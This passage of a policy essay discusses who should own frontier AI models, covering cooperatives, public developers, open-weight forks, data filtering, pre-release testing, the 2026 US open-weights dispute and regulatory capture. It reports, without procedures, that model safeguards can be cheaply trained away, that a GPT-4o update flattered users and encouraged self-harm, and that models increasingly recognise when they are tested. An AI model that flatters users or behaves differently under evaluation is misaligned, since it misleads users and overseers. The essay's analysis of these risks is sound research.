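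Large capital needs make the problem worse. A gigawatt of compute costs $38 billion to build, or $760 up front from each of 50 million members. Cooperative shares usually pay limited returns and do not rise in value with the business, so they attract few outside investors. A member who expects to leave in two years also has little reason to vote for a data centre that will pay off in five.

The cooperative could borrow instead. American rural electric cooperatives have done this since the 1930s, with low-interest federal loans, and they show that a capital-intensive cooperative can last. But their members all buy the same electricity, and a power line can earn money for decades. An AI cooperative's collateral would be chips, which lose much of their value within five years, and a model, which might become obsolete sooner.

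### Public compute, federations and lower prices

Defenders of cooperatives can answer the capital problem by proposing that the state buy the computers. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers, according to *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *If open source is to win, it must go public*. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that computing time is worth $15 million to $30 million, while OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. Tan and colleagues concede that the consortium's models are still unremarkable compared with the best open-weight models.

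A federation can reduce disagreement, because its members only have to agree on a shared base model and can adapt their own copies. It can also stop them from wasting compute. Tan and colleagues describe how separate projects for Finnish, Swedish, Italian and other languages split Europe's public computing time, leaving no project with enough to train a frontier model.

The remaining answer is that users do not need dividends because they gain from lower prices. Owning compute costs about a third less than renting it, and a cooperative that owned its compute could in principle pass on that saving. But OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns, so its investors are paying part of its customers' bills. A cooperative that charged the full cost could not undercut a company that charges less than cost. It would have a better chance if it survived until the subsidies ended.

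### BLOOM, Apertus, OLMo and Tapestry

The best-known shared models come from universities, charities and research consortia.

| | BLOOM | Apertus | OLMo 3 | Tapestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2022 | September 2025, version 1.5 in July 2026 | November 2025 | First trials finished in September 2026 |
| Kind of organisation | Research collaboration | Public universities and computing centre | Charity | Consortium under a non-profit |
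| Main funding | French public compute grant worth about €3 million | Swiss public research money | Paul Allen's philanthropy, US government, Nvidia | Partners and sponsors, with fundraising under way |
| Compute | 384 chips for almost four months | Up to 4,096 chips | Up to 1,024 chips | Partners' own machines |
| Who decides | Working groups, with Hugging Face coordinating | A steering committee | Ai2's managers and board | The AI Alliance's boards, with project leaders |
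| What is open | Weights, code and much of the data, with some uses banned | Weights, code and data | Weights, code, data and intermediate versions | Code and findings so far |

A common rule of thumb gives the compute for a training run as six operations for each weight and each token of training text. BLOOM had 176 billion weights and read 366 billion tokens, which comes to about 4 × 10²³ operations. The larger Apertus model had 70 billion weights and read 15 trillion tokens:

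6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is sixteen times as much as BLOOM, but still below the 10²⁵ that GPT-4 reached in 2023. At a realistic speed of 300 trillion operations per second per chip, it takes about 5.8 million chip-hours, costing $9 million to $18 million at the same rental prices. Ai2 put the cost of its 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. These figures cover a single training run and exclude staff and failed experiments.

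BLOOM was the closest of the four to a community project. More than 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries divided the work through BigScience, a year-long workshop that Hugging Face coordinated. In the project's own tests, the model did about as well in English as the original GPT-3 from 2020 and worse than newer rivals. Garrido-Merchán argues that public compute, collective work and open weights together make a commons durable, and cites BLOOM as an example. But BigScience had no permanent organisation or income and never produced a successor on the same scale, and by 2026 BLOOM was mainly of historical interest.

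Apertus has steadier support. Three public institutions, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), built it on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. They published their methods and the training data, which excludes websites that had refused AI crawlers. Before any tuning for chat, the first version averaged 67.5 per cent on a set of basic language tests, against 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. But the Llama model was already a year old, and OpenAI had released the far stronger GPT-5 a month before Apertus.

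CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July and promised regular updates in the coming years. The new version can work with images, reason at length and follow instructions better, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus models more than four million times by September, but that the models were still weak on key tasks. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page describes them as competitive with the best open models of the same size, which is a modest claim because the strongest open-weight models are many times larger.

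The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops OLMo, is a charity that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $75 million and $77 million over five years for open models. In Ai2's own tests, OLMo 3 solved about 73 per cent of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, slightly more than Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model of the same size. GPT-5 solved about 95 per cent. Ai2 also offers a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer, which comes closer to Ostrom's idea of monitoring than anything the leading companies provide. Outsiders can use it to check the model, but they have no vote on what Ai2 trains next.

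All three models show that a public or charitable developer can produce a respectable open model with less than $20 million of compute, but none suggests that this is enough to reach the frontier. In *The Moonshot*, a critique of plans for sovereign AI, Leicht complains that supporters of these plans have to "pretend that you can build AGI in a coworking space in Stockholm".

### Training together without sharing data

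Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026, is the most ambitious of the four projects. It aims to train a frontier model across many countries without collecting their data in one place. Each partner receives a copy of the base model, trains it on local data and sends back the changed weights. The core team merges these weights and sends out the improved base model. Each partner may also develop its own version.

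Merging usually means taking an average. In a common method, each partner's share of the average equals its share of the training data. If three partners hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the data, each new weight is

0.6 × (first partner's weight) + 0.3 × (second partner's weight) + 0.1 × (third partner's weight)

The smallest partner might have an equal vote at meetings and still have little effect on the model. The partners could agree to give each partner equal weight in the average, but this might make the model worse if the smallest partner's data were poor or repetitive.

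The first trials linked India's BharatGen and Australia's Monash University with sites in Sydney and Virginia. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page reports that halving the number of merges while keeping total training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had better equipment, finished early and merged only a couple of updates from its Australian partner. This is a technical version of Hansmann's problem, because a well-equipped partner has less to gain from waiting for the others. Training on local cultural material also changed how a model answered surveys about values without significantly changing how it behaved in open-ended use. The Alliance deserves credit for publishing these results, which weaken its case for culturally distinct national versions.

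The Alliance planned to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale attempt would come in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the partners could find enough compute, data and money. By December, Tapestry had shown that distant institutions could train together, but it had no model to compare with the leading ones.

The AI Alliance calls its project "community-owned" in *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*. Each partner keeps its data and machines. But under the Alliance's published rules, the boards of two non-profits make the main financial and legal decisions, a steering committee advises them, and project leaders run the daily work. The rules describe no general vote of the members. According to the Alliance's *Leadership* page, an IBM director chairs the board of the charitable non-profit, and neither BharatGen nor Monash has a seat on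 it.

None of BLOOM, Apertus, OLMo and Tapestry is a cooperative. BLOOM and Apertus are publicly funded research, OLMo comes from a charity with public and corporate grants, and Tapestry is a consortium inside a non-profit whose application for charitable tax status was still pending in November. BharatGen is similarly mixed, and IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative* describes it as a not-for-profit company that unites several Indian institutes. Tapestry's organisers were still working out its governance in autumn 2026, and it could become a cooperative if its partners gained equal votes over the base model.

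### Paying to run open models

Tan and colleagues think that even a well-funded open model will fail if governments pay only to train it. Most people cannot run a large model themselves. When they use a private host, the host keeps the questions, complaints and corrections that could improve the next version. The model's developer learns little, while a company like OpenAI learns from its own users every day. Tan and colleagues therefore want public money for running models and for later rounds of training, along with rules that make the operators answer to the public.

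Llama's wide lead over OLMo in downloads partly supports this. However, LAION's CLAP, which links sounds to text, had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026, more than twice as many as the Llama model. Tan and colleagues treat CLAP as an exception that shows the value of public supercomputers, because LAION trained it on them. CLAP's popularity also suggests that a small, useful open model can spread without a public service to run it. The argument for public deployment applies mainly to models too large for ordinary computers.

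Critics reply that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that companies can withdraw what they offer. Meta has reportedly stopped making new Llama models, and Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. But neither decision removed weights already downloaded, and other hosts can still run them. A shortage of hosts is therefore a weaker reason for public deployment than the loss of feedback.

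The Public AI Inference Utility is the main attempt to provide such a service. This non-profit combines donated compute from several countries and lets people use Apertus and other public models for free. Anyone can chat with the larger Apertus 1.5 model, and developers can build the models into their own software. Donors can leave, however, and the utility has to limit use when demand exceeds the compute they provide. At OpenAI's 2025 cost of roughly $8 a user, serving a million people would cost $8 million a year, almost as much as the lower estimate for training Apertus. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, but the cost would still recur every year.

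In September 2026, the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. The public utility had already been running Apertus models before then. This supports the claim that developers need users, but a contract with a private company may be enough to reach them.

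Current AI, a non-profit, is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to private AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Volunteers and partners built its first chatbot in seven weeks using Apertus. If Current AI raised the full amount and spent it all on running models, it would have $500 million a year, which could serve about 60 million people at OpenAI's 2025 cost per user. Some of the people calling for such funding belong to Current AI or the Public AI Network, so they have an interest in seeing it provided.

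Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that the public should have a right to use AI models because the models learn from knowledge the public produced. This reason for public access does not depend on competing with private companies. They also expect energy and networks to limit how much AI people can use. A public service that recognised this right would have to decide how much each person could use, as an irrigation community decides how much water each farm may take.

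### An urgent safety vote

If a cooperative learned that its model could help amateurs break into hospital networks, it might have to wait weeks for its members to meet. The law for European cooperatives, the form that READ-COOP uses, normally requires 30 days' notice of a general meeting, or 15 in urgent cases. By comparison, the whole dispute over Fable and Mythos in June 2026 lasted 19 days.

An online vote could be much faster, but members would need to know what they were voting on. If the cooperative explained the weakness to 50 million people, some would exploit it. If it withheld the details, members would be voting on whether to trust the staff, and many would mainly notice that they might lose a service they had paid for.

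The members could instead agree on emergency rules beforehand. The rules might let any two of five elected safety officers take the model offline, with the suspension ending after 30 days unless the members or an independent panel extended it. The officers would need protection from dismissal over an unpopular decision and could not work for members that profit from the model. Debian, a volunteer community that maintains a version of the Linux operating system, has a similar division of decisions. Its developers vote on major questions over several weeks, while a small security team publishes urgent fixes without a vote.

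A federation would find it harder to withdraw a model because its members hold their own copies. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a system in which reviewers could remove a single partner's contribution from the shared base, which would help if that contribution were faulty or malicious. But the same design would give each partner full control of its own version, so if the members voted to withdraw a dangerous base model, a partner that disagreed could keep running its copy.

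## Safety decisions when anyone can fork the model

A partner that keeps running its copy after the others withdraw the model has forked it. Forks are common in ordinary software, and most programmers see the right to fork as protection against bad management.

### Forks in software

In March 2024, the company behind Redis, a widely used database, replaced its open licence with a more restrictive one. Within about a week, outside contributors started a fork called Valkey, with backing from Amazon and Google. Users could switch to it with little effort, and in May 2025 Redis offered an open licence again. The threat of a fork is often enough, because maintainers who know that contributors can leave with the whole code base have a good reason to listen to them.

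A bad software fork usually does little damage. If someone copies a database program and introduces a flaw, the flaw endangers only the people who install that version and those whose data they hold. When the original maintainers fix a flaw in their own version, most users install the fix because they want to protect their data.

When software is written for attacks, a few users can harm many people even if almost every programmer declines to use it. In 2016, Mirai's creator published the code for the program, which takes over cameras and routers and uses them to flood websites with traffic. Within weeks other people were running their own versions, and one attack made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many Americans for much of a day.

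### Forks of a model

A frontier model has far more good uses than Mirai, but its forks can harm outsiders in the same way. Someone could use an altered copy to break into the computers of people who have never used the model, so a fork with a dozen users can do more harm than one with a million.

Open release also cannot be undone, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

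Repairs also fail to reach the people most likely to misuse a model. Database users install repairs to protect themselves, but a model's safeguards mostly protect other people, so a holder who wants the dangerous ability will decline the update. People with the weights and some expertise can also train safeguards away, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published text models have been altered to remove them.

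### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that good intentions alone do not prevent harm. It considers several groups that all want what is best for the world, any of which can alone take a step that affects everyone. Some will overestimate the benefits, and since the most optimistic group can go ahead without the others, the step happens more often than it should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

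Suppose ten developers have similar models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do more harm than good. If each developer has a 15 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is beneficial, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one will publish. If six of the ten had to agree before any could publish, the chance of publication would be about 0.1 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which members of a group in this position avoid acting on their own judgement alone.

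Two essays on the online forum LessWrong question how much the curse matters. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a group aware of the curse can allow for it by acting less readily. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without society's consent, and a rule of conformity would indeed have also held back many useful inventions and disclosures. Both points are weaker when a step can't be reversed, and a group that wants to do harm will not hold back to allow for the curse.

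Something close to the curse occurred in 2026. In April, Anthropic decided that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous for general release. By September, an American developer had found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China. Z.ai may have judged the danger differently or wanted customers. Either way, Anthropic's caution delayed general access to this ability by about five months.

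The same arithmetic applies to removing a safeguard. If n independent groups each have probability p of removing it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2 per cent and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent.

The formula assumes that the groups decide independently and are equally likely to act, but neither is true of real groups. If all fifty copied one respected laboratory, the chance of anyone removing the safeguard would be only 2 per cent. If forty-nine would never remove it and one certainly would, the average probability would still be 2 per cent, but removal would be certain. Because some groups want a model without safeguards, the average probability is a poor measure of the risk.

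The number of groups is also hard to estimate. Millions of people can download a model, but far fewer have the skill, data and chips to alter it. Chips are the weakest of these limits. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights (Sivesind, 2026, *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*). At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of ten common AI chips, which together cost $15 to $30 an hour to rent at the prices used earlier. The House committees put the computing cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newer model at a few thousand dollars. Skill is scarcer, but only one group needs it, because everyone else can download the altered model that group publishes.

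The chance of removal is therefore close to 100 per cent for safeguards that only teach a model to refuse. The formula is more useful for protections that are hard to undo. If only five of the fifty groups could defeat a measure, the chance of removal would fall from 64 to 10 per cent.

### Licences with use limits

A developer can publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, as BLOOM's does, and sue companies that break the terms. Most companies with assets and a reputation to protect will comply, but the licence does very little against an anonymous criminal who is already committing a more serious offence.

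Enforcement also requires the developer to recognise its model after someone has renamed and altered it. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models share an origin, and marks that developers can embed in the weights. These tools could support a lawsuit and help Hugging Face and other hosts remove forbidden versions. Removal would make those versions harder to find, but it would not destroy the copies people already have.

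Most leading developers have given up limits on use. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, a guide to the market in mid-2026, found that only Meta's Llama still had a custom licence. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, according to the House committees, but this requirement mainly protects the developer's income.

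### Staged release

A developer that plans to publish a model can first offer it to a few testers, then to the public through its own servers, and release the weights last. Until it releases the weights, the developer can correct mistakes and withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing each step towards openness on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety, not on ideology or commercial pressure.

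Z.ai used a short version of this in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's announcement that it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, while it tested and strengthened the model's controls. That is less time than the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had needed for GLM-5.2, which it finished assessing 22 days after release, going by the dates in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

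Delaying the release of a model's weights can protect people even if the released version is no safer, because software companies can use the model to find and repair flaws in their products before attackers have it. But the delay gives little further protection once a competitor releases the weights of an equally capable model. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyberattacks. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If a public developer held back its weights for a year, another organisation would probably publish an equivalent model first.

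### Access without weights

The surest way to prevent forks is never to publish the weights. The developer can still let people use the model over the internet, give outside researchers deeper access for testing, and let customers train their own versions on its servers. Withholding the weights doesn't make a model safe, since users find ways past the safeguards of closed models too, and someone may steal the weights. But it lets the developer watch for misuse and respond, for example by cutting off an abuser.

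Engineers are also studying arrangements between open and closed release. A developer could keep part of the model on its servers and give users the rest, though attackers have easily reconstructed the missing parts of small models. It could tie the model to certified hardware, which few users would have. It could also publish the model in encrypted form, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods handle only tens of millions of weights, and DeepSeek's R1 has more than ten thousand times as many.

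All of these let the owner decide who may use the model, which is what supporters of openness want to avoid. Public ownership would make this more acceptable only if users had a legal right to access and could appeal when the developer refused.

### Control of large compute

A government can find and regulate data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which gives it some control over who trains the next frontier model. It has much less control over existing models, because it cannot stop people from copying the files, and altering a model takes thousands of dollars of computing rather than billions. Cloud companies could refuse to serve known criminals, but they could easily overlook someone renting ten chips among millions.

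A fixed limit on training compute also restricts capabilities less each year as training methods improve. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* cites estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, while an equally capable model would have cost $450,000 by September 2022. Limits on chip exports have a similar weakness, since at least one developer has already trained a competitive open-weight model without any Nvidia hardware. Controlling compute can still delay progress at the frontier, but it cannot permanently enforce a decision about a published model.

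### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to build a model that never learns the dangerous material. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. They trained one on ordinary text and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for the others.

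Their filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version, used for the last phase of training, used a small AI model to check the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute for training.

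The researchers tested the models with public questions about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on the missing material. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

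In absolute terms, this is still a low barrier, because 300 million tokens is about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data. A later estimate put the computing cost of undoing the filtering at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to get than compute. The harmless collection they used cost more than $200,000 to create, together with its tests.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as a search tool would supply it. An extra safeguard helped, but none of the defences withstood a combined attack. The models were much weaker than commercial ones, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for practical laboratory work. Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge than for attitudes, such as a willingness to write abusive text.

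Three studies from 2026 have taken the idea further. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, leaving the model as good as one trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

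*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a less comforting result for specialised biology models. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and larger models lost more. But people with the relevant data could restore the lost performance using only about $80 of computing time, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so it might be a real obstacle for a much larger model, though nobody has tested this.

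In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than twenty times as much retraining to reach an ordinary model's level as one trained with filtering alone. If that ratio held for large models and dangerous subjects, retraining that costs $100 after filtering alone would cost $2,000, which a criminal group could still afford.

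Filtering may make biological knowledge considerably harder to misuse if the missing text is hard to find. It looks less promising for cyberattacks, the danger that worried governments most in 2026. Whether filtering can limit abilities that attackers and defenders share is an open question for Casper and colleagues, and a model trained without information about software flaws cannot help a hospital repair them. Filtering also creates a problem for fully open projects that promise to publish all their data, because they would need to withhold the filtered-out material, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they published their models and code.

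### Testing before release

Since a release can't be undone, a developer has to test what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company asked whether an attacker could raise the model's abilities in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks to the level it classes as "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

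To answer the first question, OpenAI trained private versions to be as dangerous as it could make them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even these did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most biology tests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published, so the review was less independent than an official inspection would be.

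Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Most outside testing happens after release, when it can warn users but can no longer change the decision to release. For example, three weeks after GLM-5.2 became available to download, CAISI found its safeguards and security mixed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is making testing harder.

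Models can also cause trouble without anyone altering them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave when they act on their own. In October, Nvidia and Microsoft published risk guidance and tests for companies that use open-weight models. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes further safety training for Nvidia's own open models in four of the risk areas. This work helps companies that want a well-behaved model, but it does not restrain someone who wants to misuse one.

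### The case for openness

Publishing the weights lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. After DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could study the inner workings of a model close to the frontier. With a closed model, the company decides what researchers can see and can end their access if it dislikes the results. Much of the research on safeguards also depends on open models, including the experiments with filtering.

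A copy also protects its holder from an unreliable owner. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines could keep using it after a withdrawal like that of Fable and Mythos. But being unable to recall a model is dangerous when the model is harmful, and no technical design provides the protection without that danger.

Defenders also benefit from open models. A bank can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending confidential code to another company, and a small organisation that no developer would choose as an early tester can still get the model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That is reasonable for a company choosing software, but it does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release, which depends on how quickly defenders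 can repair the flaws they find.

Supporters of openness are most persuasive when they ask how much risk a particular release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls this the marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with the model beyond what they could already do with closed models or a web search. The paper examined seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not made this comparison. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that marginal risk was the right measure. Many evaluations still leave it out, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

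Judging an open model by the risk it adds to what is already available can prevent pointless restrictions, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equivalent one is a free download. But the result depends on the starting point. If each new open model makes an attack 10 per cent easier than the last one did, each release adds little risk, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as easy. Developers can also cite one another's releases as evidence that their own add nothing. Each model should therefore be compared with what was available at a fixed earlier date as well as with its latest rivals. Comparisons with closed models should also account for their monitoring, which open models lack.

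### The American dispute of 2026

The success of Chinese open-weight models turned these arguments into a political dispute. The news site DIGIT reported that by July President Trump was raising the possibility of sanctions on the models, amid accusations that their developers had copied American technology, and members of Congress were debating a "kill switch" for AI models. A kill switch could work for a model on its developer's servers, but it would be of little use against someone who has the weights and can run a version without it.

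On 24 July, a group of technology companies published a joint letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody controls the weights after release, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use and that a few closed models would create single points of failure. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

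Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's position tends to follow from how it makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has. OpenAI's signature does not fit this pattern well, but the company gave up little by signing. Meta signed three months after releasing Muse Spark, its first closed model.

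In Congress, both defenders and critics of open models wanted more American ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill to promote their use and publicise the risks of Chinese alternatives advanced in September.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report on Chinese models that the Republican chairmen of two House committees published on 20 November. Their seven-month investigation, which included documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, found that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading ones. The chairmen compared this to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They argued that a model is harder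 to trace than a radio mast because a company can rename it and build it into other products. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

The report combines two different worries. One is that American companies will depend on Chinese developers, who might raise prices or build in hidden flaws. The recommendations address this fairly well. The other is that criminals and hostile states can use powerful open models for attacks. As a warning, the chairmen cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Removing Chinese models from American offices would not have stopped that attacker, who could have used an equally capable American open model instead.

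The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, took the other side. On 2 December, it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, emphasising lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members build products on these models and would pay more without them. In August, its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, had asked the government to keep federal purchasing neutral and to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release" (BSA, 2026, *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*).

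Holding a company responsible for how it uses a model makes sense when the company can be found and has something to lose. It works badly against the attacker in the South Korean case and anyone who releases a fork anonymously. For the most capable models, Congress could also require developers to test altered versions before publishing the weights. This duty would fall on the few developers that can train such models, while they could still decide to withhold the weights. But Congress cannot impose it on Z.ai or DeepSeek in China, so only American developers would bear the cost of testing unless the Chinese government adopted a similar rule.

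## How each form of ownership can be captured, and what protects it

Many signatories of the open-weights letter stand to profit from the policy they recommend, but a company's financial interest in a policy does not show that it has captured anyone. Good policies also make money for somebody, so a useful definition of capture has to require more than a financial interest.

### A test for capture

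*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets three conditions for calling a regulation or agency captured. First, the accuser must define the public interest in a way that others could dispute or disprove. Second, policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards a narrower one. Third, the group that gained must have pursued the change effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss had regulated industries in mind, but they accept that a union or another interest could be the captor. The test can therefore also cover capture by a ministry, a supplier or a developer's own staff.

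Few accusations of regulatory capture are backed by sufficient evidence. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to end railway regulation, because he expected the new regulator to come to see things the railways' way. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was a prediction, so it isn't evidence of what the regulator did. The strongest American case they know is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares until deregulation, but they find the proof incomplete even there.

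They also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains from an agency but less than it should, from strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. If a public AI developer overpaid for chips because a supplier had influenced its board, that would probably be weak capture. If it gave opposition politicians' chats to the governing party, that would be strong capture.

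Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can define the public interest. The wording of a public developer's founding law therefore matters. If the law required the developer to charge all hospitals the same, anyone with the price list could check whether it complied, whereas nobody could prove that it had broken a duty to "benefit everyone".

### Private companies, states and cooperatives under the test

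An ordinary private company exists to make money for its shareholders. If it puts profit before safety, it may do great harm, but nobody has diverted it from its purpose.

OpenAI is a harder case because it began in 2015 as a non-profit with a stated duty to humanity. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud supplier, which had offered them jobs. Many of these employees stood to make money from a planned share sale. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Two years later, OpenAI converted its business into a company with ordinary shares, of which Microsoft held about 27 per cent and the non-profit about 26 per cent.

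OpenAI's purpose is on record, and so is the pressure from staff and a supplier. The evidence that OpenAI shifted away from that purpose is weaker. The old board never fully explained why it dismissed Altman, so nobody can show that humanity would have been better off without him in charge, and the non-profit still appoints the company's directors.

The American government's framework for testing new models fails the test for another reason. Its text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the edits that the largest developers proposed moved it towards their interests. Secrecy can also hide a conflict inside an agency, as it did at the Atomic Energy Commission.

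The clearest case of capture is Pedernales in Texas, the largest electric cooperative in the United States, where the board long controlled who could stand for election to it. Members sued in 2007, and the cooperative opened its elections. In 2010, a jury convicted the former general manager over cooperative money secretly passed through a law firm to his brother and a director's son. Few members had been watching, which is normal. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that supports local ownership, found in 2016 that turnout in most American electric cooperatives was below 10 per cent. In an AI cooperative with 50 million members, a 10 per cent turnout would let 2.5 million people win any vote. The staff or a few large users could organise that many people more easily than scattered individuals could.

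### How a captor gets in

The least visible way to capture a public developer is through appointments. A minister picks a sympathetic chair, the chair picks the chief executive, and the chief executive picks the head of safety. The minister can then influence the developer without anyone giving an improper order. In an international developer, the host country has a similar advantage because it can supply most of the staff.

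A budget threat works faster. The cost of staying at the frontier has been growing several-fold a year, so a finance ministry does not have to cut a developer's budget to put pressure on it. The ministry can hold the budget level until the developer asks what it must do to get more money.

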